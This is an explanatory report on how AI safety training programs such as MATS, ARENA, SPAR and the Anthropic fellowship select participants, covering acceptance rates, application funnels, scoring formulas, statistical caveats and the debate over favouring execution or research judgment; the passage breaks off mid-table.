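# How AI safety training programs select their participants

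## What are these programs, and what happens to an application?

AI safety training programs are courses, mentored research placements and fellowships that bring people into research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The shortest last six days, and the longest last more than a year with extensions. They take undergraduates, software engineers, academics from other fields and policy professionals. Most have far more applicants than places. The programs' choices of participants affect who works in the field. MATS, one of the largest fellowships, reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

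Programs use different words for the same roles. A fellow is someone a program has admitted (called a "scholar" in older documents and a "mentee" in some programs). A mentor is the researcher who supervises a fellow and often picks them. A stream is a mentor, or a small group of mentors, taking fellows for a shared research agenda.

### The main kinds of program

Courses are the least demanding of these programs. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free and online, and consists of 30 hours of reading and small-group discussion over six days or six weeks. BlueDot, a philanthropic startup that runs several such courses, selects participants by written application. According to BlueDot's *Avoid technical AI safety application mistakes*, most rejected applicants had misunderstood the course's purpose, lacked the technical grounding or shown too little commitment to acting on what they learned.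 ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a much more demanding course in which about 30 people study machine-learning engineering in person in London for four to five weeks. It pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend. Applicants fill out a form, take a coding assessment and then have an online interview.

The leading example of part-time remote mentoring is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes three-month projects that take 5 to 20 hours a week, so participants can keep a job or continue a degree. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Mentors, rather than the SPAR team, choose who joins these projects. SPAR's *Advice for applying* explains that each mentor shortlists people by their own criteria and judges every project application separately.

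Full-time fellowships pay people to do research for several months, usually in Berkeley or London. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS provides 12 weeks with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and a budget for computing power. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and also work with a research manager, a staff member who helps when a project stalls. Other fellowships vary the arrangement:

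- LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) runs for 13 weeks and puts fellows in teams of three or four to write a paper. It selects by a skills assessment and an interview, and matches people to projects only after they arrive.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI, known as GovAI, takes people for three months of policy research. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* sets out a written submission, an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, a paid work test (a graded task resembling the real work) and an interview.
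- Astra belongs to Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* pairs fellows with senior mentors from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation lists an initial screening, a coding test and referral check, work tests and an interview.
- Pivotal Research funds nine weeks in London, according to Pivotal Research's *Inside Pivotal*, on topics from technical safety to the overlap of AI and biology.

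AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each for four months. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape them. According to Anthropic's posting for its 2026 cohorts, applicants go through an application and reference check, then technical assessments and interviews, then a research discussion. Constellation runs the applications and interviews for Anthropic. More than 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time, so the selection is partly early hiring. OpenAI began a pilot in September 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) asked for references and said it would prioritize research ability, technical judgment and execution over credentials. The pilot also uses Constellation's workspace and directs applicants' questions to a Constellation address, so Constellation is involved in three of the fellowships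 described above.

### One application to MATS

The most detailed public data on selection are about MATS, which currently uses both central screening and selection by mentors. General applications for the cohort starting on January 19, 2027 were due on September 6, 2026. MATS asked applicants to choose one or more of seven broad research areas, called tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity.

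Applicants describe their background and write two long answers of roughly 200 to 600 words each. Some tracks add one to three questions. Applicants also take a 20-minute reasoning test covering numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning. They name two references, whom MATS contacts at the next stage, and only for selected candidates. MATS tells people to set aside a few hours, or more if they apply to several tracks. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) estimated that the general application would take one to two hours, so the first step has become longer within a year.

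Stage 2 took place in September and differed by track. Empirical applicants first take one or two standardized assessments of research taste (judgment about which questions and experiments are worth doing) and technical implementation. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who pass then choose and rank streams and answer each stream's questions. The answers are usually short, though some streams ask for a research proposal. Applicants to the other six tracks go straight to choosing streams. An empirical applicant spends roughly a full working day on the application before any mentor reads it.

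In October and early November, mentors read the applications to their streams, often invited applicants to interviews or set their own work tests, and ranked the applicants they would like to work with. These interviews and tests vary in length by stream. A final matching step combined the mentors' rankings with the applicants' rankings. MATS scheduled offers for early to mid-November, about two months after the deadline and two months before the start.

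When matching uses both sides' preferences, an applicant can be ranked by a stream without being admitted. Suppose a stream with one place ranks applicants A, B and C in that order, and A prefers another stream that also wants A. The place goes to B, and C gets no offer despite having impressed a mentor enough to be listed. In data on MATS, a "ranked" applicant is anyone whom at least one stream listed, whether or not they were admitted.

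Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months after the fellowship. MATS's *Autumn 2026* says roughly 80% of fellows who applied in recent cohorts were accepted. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work in the program, evidence that isn't available when fellows are first selected.

### Two ways to choose wrongly

A program can admit someone who turns out to be unsuited to research, or reject someone who would have done well. A bad admission uses up a stipend, a desk and a mentor's time, and the mentor sees the mistake. A bad rejection is harder to detect because nobody supervises the rejected applicants or rates their research, so the program has no record of how well they do. A program that learns only from its records will therefore notice only its bad admissions, and I expect that to make it more cautious about whom it admits.

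Repeat applications give a partial view of the missing cases. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times before. Some of those earlier rejections were presumably mistakes, but an applicant may also have improved in the meantime or faced weaker competition. *Capacity constraints make admissions processes less predictable*, a paper on predicting admissions with machine learning, sets out formally how one person's admission depends on who else applied when places are limited. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than a failed exam is. Limited places also link the two errors, since every unsuited person who is admitted keeps somebody else out.

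### How to read the statistics

AUC measures how well a score separates the applicants a program selected from those it did not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unselected one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If a program selects two applicants who scored 9 and 6 and rejects two who scored 7 and 3, the selected applicant has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A high AUC shows that a score agrees with the selectors' decisions, which may be wrong.

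Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no consistent trend) to 1 (perfectly in step). Spearman's correlation, written ρ, compares rankings. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a person's two ranks and n is the number of people. If four fellows come first, second, third and fourth on a test, and their mentor ranks them second, first, fourth and third, each fellow's two ranks differ by one, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. When one ranking comes from the application and the other from later performance, the correlation measures predictive validity.

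Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent ratings of the same applicant agree. If one reviewer scores three essays 8, 5 and 3 and another scores them 7, 5 and 2, reliability is high. If the second reviewer instead gives 3, 8 and 5, reliability is low, and an applicant's result depends on who reads the essay. Low reliability limits predictive validity, because a score that changes with the reader cannot predict much about the applicant.

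Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when only people who passed a selection are observed. For example, suppose six applicants score 1 to 6 on a test, and if all were admitted, they would perform in the same order except that those who scored 1 and 2 would swap places, as would those who scored 4 and 5. The rank correlation between score and performance would be 0.89. If only the top three are admitted, one swapped pair remains among three people and the correlation drops to 0.5, although the test has not changed. A correlation near zero among fellows therefore does not prove that a test was useless for screening the whole pool.

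### The MATS selection analysis

Much of the detailed evidence on MATS comes from one document, the MATS (2026) selection analysis. It is a set of 31 short analyses, published on the web and dated May 10, 2026, that was meant to inform the design of selection for autumn 2026. It covers application data from five cohorts, mentor evaluations (mentors' ratings of fellows during the program), alumni publications and an alumni survey. It has no named author. It appears to be a working document written with a language model's help, because its notes mention "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, the kind of instruction file that Anthropic's coding assistant reads.

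The analysis identifies cohorts by number. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* also traces how the first review of applications moved from the streams to the center:

| Cohort | Season | Who reviewed applications |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | Each stream |
| 7.0 | Winter 2025 | Each stream |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | Each stream |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | Each stream, with a partial central review |
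| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | Central review, then streams |
| 11.0 | Autumn 2026 | Central review, then streams |

The cohort starting in January 2027 would be 12.0 by the same count. Under the older system, an applicant dealt with many separate selectors. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who had 40 mentors to choose from, interviewed with 12 and received offers from 5.

Sample size is the document's most serious limit. Its tables on the applicant pool cover many people, 2,203 for cohort 10.0 alone, but its findings about performance rest on dozens. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores on a commercial coding assessment with mentor evaluations. It has both for only 57, 70 and 71 fellows in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, although cohort 9.0 had 1,296 completed applications. With 57 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible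 with a true value from about −0.26 to +0.26, before any allowance for range restriction. The analysis also doesn't correct overall for the number of comparisons it runs, so some of its isolated findings are probably due to chance. Results that recur in several cohorts deserve more weight.

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* examines the composite score, the weighted sum of graded attributes that MATS used in 2026 to decide which applicants reached the mentors. Among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, the score predicted with an AUC of 0.82 which of them streams would rank. Among the 791 who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68, a drop that shows range restriction. The 0.82 is partly circular, because mentors could not rank people whose applications they never saw.

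Some counts differ from page to page. The number of people who advanced is 791 in one place and about 600 in another, probably partly because the larger count includes applicants whom MATS let through by other routes. The total for cohort 10.0 is either 2,210 or 2,203, depending on whether seven duplicates are counted.

In other cases, the text summarizes a table incorrectly. The text on the composite score says applicants in the bottom three fifths "essentially never" reached the mentors, but the table beside it shows that between 16% and 31% of them did. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's grew, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%. The same table shows doctoral applicants dropping from 28% to 8% between cohorts 9.0 and 10.0, but the 10.0 column adds up to only 75%, so missing data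 may account for much of the drop. Where text and table disagree, the table is more reliable, though the tables also need checking for missing data.

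## How many people apply, and how many get in?

Most full-time programs that publish figures admit fewer than one applicant in ten, and a few admit fewer than one in twenty. The rates are hard to compare because some programs count everyone who submitted a first form, while others count only people who finished every stage. The number of offers also differs from the number of people who attend.

ARENA, for example, received 571 applications for its eighth round, which ran in London in May and June 2026. The summary of its impact report mentions 30 offers, but the detailed account reports that 35 people were selected and 8 of them could not attend. The figure of 35 is consistent with the 27 people who started, and it gives an acceptance rate of 6.1%. Counting only those who started, the rate is 4.7%.

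Pivotal says it accepts around 3% of applicants and that similar programs accept 1–5%. At 3%, a cohort of about 25 fellows implies some 830 applications a round. There are also fellowships in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places. The foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports an acceptance rate of around one in 100 for a three-month program in Cape Town that took 10 people.

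The only overall acceptance rates available for SPAR and for ERA, an in-person research fellowship, are second-hand. They come from *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* by yeedrag (2025), who applied to both. Yeedrag's belief that about 20% of ERA applicants reached the second round matches the share that ERA's *About the Fellowship* gives for winter 2027.

| Program and round | Applications | Admitted | Rate | What the rate counts |
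|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | no figure | no figure | 33% | Applicants, stage unspecified |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 461 | 69 | 15% | All applicants; entry to a training phase |
| MATS, summer 2025 | about 2,280 (inferred) | 98 | 4.3% | First-stage applicants |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | about 7% | Applicants who completed every stage |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% | Offers per general application |
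| ARENA 5.0, 2025 | about 330 | 28 | 8.5% | In-person participants per application |
| ARENA 6.0, 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 9.6% | Participants per application |
| ARENA 7.0, January 2026 | about 370 | 34 | 9.2% | People selected per application |
| ARENA 8.0, May 2026 | 571 | 35 | 6.1% | People selected per application |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | no figure | about 25 | about 3% | Typical rate over several rounds |
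| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% | Fellows per application |
| Cooperative AI, Cape Town, 2026 | no figure | 10 | about 1% | Applicants, stage unspecified |
| ERA, winter 2026 | no figure | no figure | about 1% | Second-hand |
| SPAR, fall 2025 | no figure | no figure | about 18% | Second-hand; a place on any project |

There appear to be no public application counts for the Anthropic fellowship, Astra, LASR Labs, GovAI, AI Safety Camp (an online research program) or BlueDot Impact's courses. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 people and has since taken more than 200, so the number of places has grown quickly. Without application numbers, outsiders can't tell whether getting in has become easier.

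### MATS since 2022

MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022, its first cohort with open applications, and 15% a year later. The acceptance rate had fallen further by summer 2026, because applications had grown almost fivefold since summer 2023 while the number of people admitted had nearly doubled.

In 2023, MATS described mentors' time as the main limit on places. Finding willing mentors no longer seems to be the difficulty. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that cohort, which had 57 mentors. For winter 2026, MATS accepted 27% of mentor applicants.

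MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists completed applications for five cohorts: 1,184 in summer 2024, 878 in winter 2025, 1,454 in summer 2025, 1,296 in winter 2026 and 2,210 in summer 2026. Much of the fluctuation looks seasonal. Applications rose 23% and then 52% from one summer to the next, and 48% between the two winters. MATS describes the share of applicants enrolled as students as fairly stable across cohorts, which counts against the obvious explanation that more students apply for summer cohorts because of their long break.

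The increase to 2,210 may also be smaller than it looks. If 98 fellows were 4.3% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025, about 2,280 people applied at that stage, but only 1,454 appear in the list of completed applications. The older total therefore seems to leave out about 800 people who started but didn't finish the later parts, such as the stream-specific questions. In 2026, completing the general form was enough to count as an applicant.

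On that reading, about as many people approached MATS in summer 2025 as in summer 2026, and the share admitted rose from 4.3% to 5.7%. Someone who compared the 2026 rate with the other 2025 figure, 7%, would conclude that admission had become harder.

### The summer 2026 funnel

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the fullest breakdown of a single round. The last column below shows the 126 offers divided by the number of people at each stage.

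| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Offers as a share of this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted the general application | 2,203 | 100% | 5.7% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 6.3% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 15.7% |
| Engaged by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 66.7% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | – |

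The first screen removed only 212 people. MATS then used its composite score to cut the remaining 1,991 to 804. In total, 1,399 applicants (64%) left the process before mentors reviewed them. "Engaged" mostly means that a stream invited the applicant to a work test or an interview. Streams ranked 189 people for a planned cohort of 120 fellows, and the 63 ranked applicants who didn't get an offer went on a waiting list.

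Any figure in the last column could be called "the acceptance rate". The relevant figure is 5.7% for someone about to apply and about 16% for someone whose application has reached the mentors.

The 2,203 applicants could each choose several tracks, and they made 3,465 choices in total. Those who chose the Empirical track received offers most often (6.4%), followed by those who chose Technical Governance (5.4%), Theory (5.2%), Policy & Strategy (3.8%) and Compute Infrastructure (2.2%). According to the commentary beside these counts, Theory and Compute Infrastructure had higher pass rates than Empirical at most stages. The counts support this only at the mentor stage, where streams ranked 33% of the remaining applicants who had chosen Theory and 23% of those who had chosen Empirical.

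The success rates by track are imprecise because a person who chose both Empirical and Theory and received one offer counts as a success in both, whichever stream made the offer.

### Why the numbers rose

Growing interest in the field is the simplest explanation, and ARENA provides some evidence for it. Its applications rose by 54% between the rounds that opened in September 2025 and February 2026, while it still advertised in fairly narrow channels, mainly a specialist job board, AI safety groups and its own growing mailing list. A single increase is weak evidence, though, since ARENA's applications had fallen from about 330 to 280 between its fifth and sixth rounds. The Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellowship also drew 35% more applications in 2026 than in 2025.

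Shorter application forms probably attract more applicants, but there seems to be no published before-and-after comparison. For its summer 2026 cohort, Pivotal cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. It had built a calculator for the expected value of applying and concluded that the time required was a meaningful drawback for many applicants. Pivotal also pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts. It is not known how many applicants the shorter form or the referral payment added.

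Reapplying has also become easier. MATS lets people who applied in earlier 2026 rounds pre-fill the form. Language models may have made first applications quicker to write, too.

The remaining explanation is that each person now applies to more programs. People can apply to several, and doing so sometimes takes little extra work, but no program seems to publish how many of its applicants also applied elsewhere, so it is conjecture whether this has become more common.

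### One person, many applications

In their blog post, yeedrag reports spending about 61 hours applying to seven programs, from 3 hours on an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI to 22 hours on MATS. Much of this work could be reused. Astra accepted the same coding score and references as MATS, and yeedrag recommends polishing the general MATS answers because most fellowships ask similar questions.

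SPAR, Astra and ERA each offered the applicant a place. The applicant accepted Astra's offer and then declined a final interview at LASR Labs. The seven programs counted seven applications from one person, who filled one full-time place.

When people apply to several programs, each program looks more selective than the field as a whole. Suppose there are 1,000 people and five programs with 50 places each. If each person applies to one program and the applications spread evenly, each program receives 200 and accepts 25%. If everybody applies to all five, each program receives 1,000 applications and fills its places with 5% of them. In both cases, 250 of the 1,000 people, or 25%, get a place.

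Suppose N people each send k applications and compete for P places. If every place fills and nobody takes two, the average program admits P/(kN) of its applicants, but the share of people who get in somewhere is P/N, which is k times as large. Nobody has published a value of k for AI safety programs, so the field's overall acceptance rate is unknown.

Programs select for some of the same qualities, so a strong applicant may get several offers while others get none. An applicant therefore can't estimate their chance of an offer by multiplying a program's acceptance rate by the number of applications they send.

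SPAR reports that in fall 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If each of a person's n applications had the same independent chance p of success, that person would get at least one place with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Using the middle of each range, p is about 9% for the first group and 5% for the other two.

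People who applied more widely had a better chance of getting in overall but a lower chance per application. SPAR advises people to apply to many projects, which is sensible if the extra applications are quick. The extra applications may not have caused the whole difference, since people who send ten may also be more experienced or more determined. The choice of project also matters, because the most popular one drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five.

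MATS applicants can apply to any number of streams without tying up several places, because the final matching produces a single offer, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Separate programs have no common matching, so they can interview and make offers to people who go elsewhere. ARENA lost 9 of the 34 people it selected for its seventh round and 8 of 35 for its eighth. It attributed this to a mixture of personal circumstances, which may or may not include competing offers.

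### What it costs to read the applications

If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 2,203 applications to MATS for summer 2026, reading them all would take about 551 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work. That is more than four hours of reading for every offer, not counting interviews or work tests. Having a second person read each application independently would double the total.

Applicants collectively spend far more time. MATS estimated that the general form took one to two hours that year, so applicants spent 2,200 to 4,400 hours on it in total, or 17 to 35 hours per offer. That was before the coding tests and interviews, and 94% of applicants received no offer.

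Separate review by each stream multiplies the time that both reviewers and applicants spend. If the same 2,203 people had each applied to five streams, and each stream had spent 15 minutes per application, the reading would have taken about 2,750 hours. Under the older system, yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS for winter 2026, including 13 on questions for particular streams.

### How programs responded

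By summer 2026, MATS had moved the first review of all applications from individual streams to a central process. Language models graded the applications at that stage, so staff did not have to do the full 551 hours of reading. This left mentors with 804 people to consider between them instead of 2,203.

The drawback of central scoring is that mentors no longer see applicants who score low but have exactly the unusual skill a project needs. A shared pool can also help applicants find mentors. For example, a MATS mentor sent yeedrag a work test even though yeedrag had not applied to that mentor.

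Central screening can waste applicants' time if they learn about the projects too late. MARS, a mentoring program that starts in Cambridge and continues online, screens applicants with a general form before asking them questions about projects. One applicant, yeedrag, reached the second round and found none of the projects appealing.

Other programs narrow the applicant pool early. ERA's first form takes about two hours, and roughly four in five applicants go no further. ARENA seems to have relied more on its coding test as applications grew. Between its seventh and eighth rounds, it extended the test window from 10 days to 18 and cut the interview period from 10 days to 5. Both rounds took about five and a half weeks from deadline to decision, although the eighth had 200 more applications. ARENA doesn't publish how many people it interviewed, so the dates are only suggestive evidence of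 greater reliance on the test.

SPAR has tried to spread applications more evenly. It puts a "Fewer applications" badge on less popular projects, and for spring 2026 it had mentors review applications as they arrived. Rolling review avoids a backlog at the deadline but favors people who apply early, as SPAR warned applicants.

MATS has made its initial application form longer, so not every program has moved to a shorter one. MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026 to add places, with its first autumn cohort running from September 28 to December 4. Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17, about a month after the winter offers. Someone who doesn't get a place can therefore reapply soon, and one person can now be counted three times in a year's application total.

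## What are programs looking for?

Programs say they want people who can carry out research, choose good questions and care enough about the risks of AI to stay in the field. A test can show within hours whether someone can program, but applicants can easily say they want to reduce risk, and it is hard to check whether they mean it. Much of the debate about selection is over whether programs have come to favor the qualities that are easier to measure.

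### What programs tell applicants

Anthropic says it cares much more about "your ability to execute on research than your credentials", and it does not require a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice.

MATS expects more preparation. For summer 2026, it described its ideal applicant as someone with research experience, generally at postgraduate level, and as much knowledge of AI safety as a BlueDot course provides. In its advice to applicants, MATS says it wants people who are "genuinely committed" to the field, "not just a general career in AI", and who already know the main accounts of how AI could cause harm. MATS says in its FAQ that it doesn't require prior AI safety experience, but people can learn about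 the field by reading before they work in it.

| Quality | Anthropic | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Technical execution | Fluent Python; implements ideas quickly | Research experience; machine learning helps but is optional |
| Research judgment | Makes progress on ambiguous problems | Comfortable with open-ended problems; willing to abandon an idea |
| Knowledge of AI safety | Useful, but newcomers are welcome | Equivalent to an introductory course |
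| Motivation | Wants to reduce catastrophic risks | Committed to alignment, security and responsible governance |
| Communication | Communicates clearly | Strong writing, for policy applicants |
| Staying in the field | Wants to move into safety research full-time | Wants a career in AI safety research |

Policy programs look for a different mix of skills. MATS asks its policy applicants to be familiar with how government works and to have enough technical literacy to engage with AI systems. Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group, expects even lawyers and political scientists to have a clear technical background (*Who Should Apply?*).

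Anthropic has kept motivation among its selection criteria while widening the program. In its first call, in 2024, Anthropic said it was as interested in newcomers as in people with safety experience, provided they showed "exceptional technical ability" and a genuine commitment to or interest in safe AI. In a March 2026 posting, it listed motivation to reduce catastrophic risks first among its criteria, followed by interest in a full-time job at Anthropic. The cohort starting in January 2027 also has tracks in machine-learning systems and in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs). A wish to do safety research may count for less in those tracks.

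Unlike a list of criteria, a scoring formula shows how a program weighs one quality against another. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that, for the summer 2026 cohort, research skills made up 50% of the composite score for the empirical track, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counted for half, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. The formula had no separate component for motivation.

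No single formula can match what every mentor wants. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares the attributes that different families of empirical streams favor. According to the overview of the results, interpretability streams, which study the inner workings of models, put the most weight on mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams favored software engineering and soft skills. In streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, applicants with higher soft-skills scores were less likely to be ranked when other scores were equal.

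### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

People at MATS often describe researchers as iterators, connectors or amplifiers. The terms come from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published in May 2024, in which yams, Jones and colleagues drew on 31 interviews with senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and others:

- **Iterators** are strong experimenters. They run many experiments quickly and let each result guide the next.
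- **Connectors** are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and sometimes open a new line of research.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

Few people fit one type exactly, and experienced researchers tend to acquire the skills of all three. The types matter for selection because programs need different evidence to identify each one. Iterators have usually proved themselves elsewhere, so a program can find them from résumés and tests. If two postdocs have spent equal time in academia and one has many more papers of similar quality, yams and colleagues consider that person the better iterator. Similarly, if two people have equal coding scores, they consider the faster one the better iterator.

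Connectors are much harder to spot. Most interviewees who discussed the problem thought the reliable method was to have several experts talk with candidates at length, usually over weeks. A few thought general intelligence or a programming score would be enough. One suggested that MATS interview everyone who passed a first screen if it wanted connectors. Amplifiers have such varied careers that the main clue is management experience, which a coding test cannot detect.

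From this, yams and colleagues concluded that MATS should weight its cohorts toward iterators, who were comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. Employers also wanted them. In a comment below the report, one author wrote that a typical request was for 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. MATS's research phase also lasted only 10 weeks, so choosing people who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training a fast learner from scratch.

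A commenter objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organizations are built around one founder's idea and lack people to test it, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the field needs more ideas. The report deliberately said little about the needs of organizations that don't exist yet.

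Demand may also shift before today's fellows are far into their careers. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for an update. They still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine execution. They described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Their forecasts may be wrong, but AI systems already do a large share of the coding that iterators were hired for. A program that selects for coding speed therefore risks training people for work that is disappearing.

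MATS has since become more open to amplifiers. Its Founding & Field-Building track accepts founders and "high-agency generalists", and its applicants don't have to take the coding assessment required of empirical applicants.

### The dispute over execution and judgment

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued on the forum LessWrong, in *AI safety undervalues founders*, that the field could grow quickly without losing quality, because programs such as ARENA and MATS could hold to high standards even if outreach attracted many weak candidates. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organization that runs LessWrong, replied that filtering is harder than that. People who believe they deserve a place will work to look like the applicants programs want, which makes every method of evaluation less informative. He added that machine-learning jobs in industry are among the most prestigious and best-paid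 anywhere, so a program that leads to them will attract people who want those jobs.

Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years. Habryka disagreed, and thought the median fellow had obviously become worse. Half the fellows, Habryka said, couldn't explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Habryka granted that recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers, but thought they contributed less to the field than early fellows had. Kidd said the claim about half the fellows was wrong in Kidd's own experience, and cited rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores, as well as the fall in the acceptance rate since 2022.

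The acceptance rate is the weakest part of that reply, because it can fall whether or not the quality of fellows does. Suppose a program has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, 100 of them strong, and its screening picks out exactly those 100. Then 2,000 weaker people apply after practicing for the screening, and 5% of them, or 100, pass. The program can't tell them from the 100 strong applicants, so it fills its places at random from the 200. Its acceptance rate has fallen from 10% to 3.3%, and on average half its fellows are weak. If the 100 newcomers who passed had been strong instead, the rate would have fallen just as far with no loss of quality. Habryka argued that the worry already assumed a falling acceptance rate, so the fall couldn't refute it. Kidd replied that the figure was there to give the full picture and wasn't meant as proof in its own right.

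Mentor ratings are better evidence, but they depend on who the mentors are. Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors wanted only machine-learning skill, and asked whether MATS had plotted them separately for each mentor. Kidd largely accepted this account of the mentors. More of them did care mainly about execution, and Kidd considered that a good thing. (The later MATS selection analysis found average ratings roughly flat from summer 2024 to winter 2026, so it doesn't support a steady rise in any case.)

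Much of the disagreement between Kidd and Habryka is about what the field needs. Kidd thinks that fellows have become better at machine-learning research, and Habryka allows that they may have. Both believe that more mentors now look mainly for this skill. Kidd argues that safety teams have long lists of experiments and need capable people to run them. Habryka argues that large organizations will always create demand for people who carry out plans, even when the field is short of people who can judge which plans are worthwhile. A mentor's interests can also differ from the program's, because a mentor with 12 weeks to finish a project has good reason to pick whoever will finish it, whatever that person does afterward.

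The choice of mentors matters for the same reason. Another critic in the thread wrote that MATS had removed nearly all the mentors working on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, and that a committee including experts in their research area had advised on the decision. The critic confirmed this and called the original comment "a bit cruel". The critic also praised MATS as exceptionally well run, but still thought the field as a whole was working on the wrong things.

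Simon Lermen, a fellow in summer 2023 and again in summer 2025, guessed in a comment under *AI safety undervalues founders* that quality had gone down slightly between the two cohorts. The 2023 cohort had more very weak people, but Lermen also remembered a few very impressive ones and saw fewer like them in 2025. Some of the 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though Lermen believed most were very concerned about it. This is one person's impression, and someone with two more years of experience is harder to impress. If it is right, selection had narrowed the range of ability at both ends, which would be a bad trade if a few exceptional people produce most of the important research.

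Lermen also remembered taking an introductory safety course before the 2023 program but not before the 2025 one. Yet in its call for the summer 2025 cohort, MATS said it would expect people without that background to complete a course before training began. MATS may not have enforced this rule.

Strategic knowledge could decline without any careerism. Another commenter pointed out that early cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that many of those people have already been through the program. As cohorts grow, the share of long-standing enthusiasts falls even if every new applicant is sincere. Nobody seems to have tested how well fellows understand the case for existential risk, so Habryka's "half" remains a guess. Giving each cohort a short closed-book test would show how many fellows understand it.

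### Prestige and who applies

A program's reputation can affect who applies. *tilmanr's Shortform* suggests that established programs reach people who care about reputation, while new ones attract people who trust the community and will risk joining something unproven. tilmanr, who took part in ARENA's first cohort and organized Pivotal's first fellowship, thinks willingness to join a new program might loosely correlate with later success in AI safety. Two first cohorts are weak evidence for this, and people who joined the field when it was small also had less competition for jobs.

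Some programs try to discourage prestige seekers. MATS advises people to reconsider if they mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal", and Sydney AI Safety gives a similar warning to anyone looking for "a high-prestige program". Such warnings may help honest people who have misjudged the program, but they won't deter someone who wants the credential and is willing to hide that motive.

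### Can a program measure motivation?

Motivation matters because a program can't control what people do with their training. One commenter in the LessWrong thread, who helped run AI safety recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020, said their clearest effect was on a participant who had been uninterested in AI safety. The participant decided to work on it, then a few months later quit their job to build more capable AI at OpenAI. But some useful work, such as building software tools for safety researchers, needs skill more than conviction, so the case for testing motivation is strongest where fellows will later choose their own direction.

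In the application for its summer 2026 cohort, MATS tried to measure motivation in three ways. It asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks, and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. It also asked which kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, and how long they had been involved. MATS then compared the answers with the streams' choices. The table divides 2,199 applicants into fifths by their score on the ranking question.

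| Fifth | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream | Invited to a work test or interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 18.5% |
| Middle | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 26.1% |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 26.9% |
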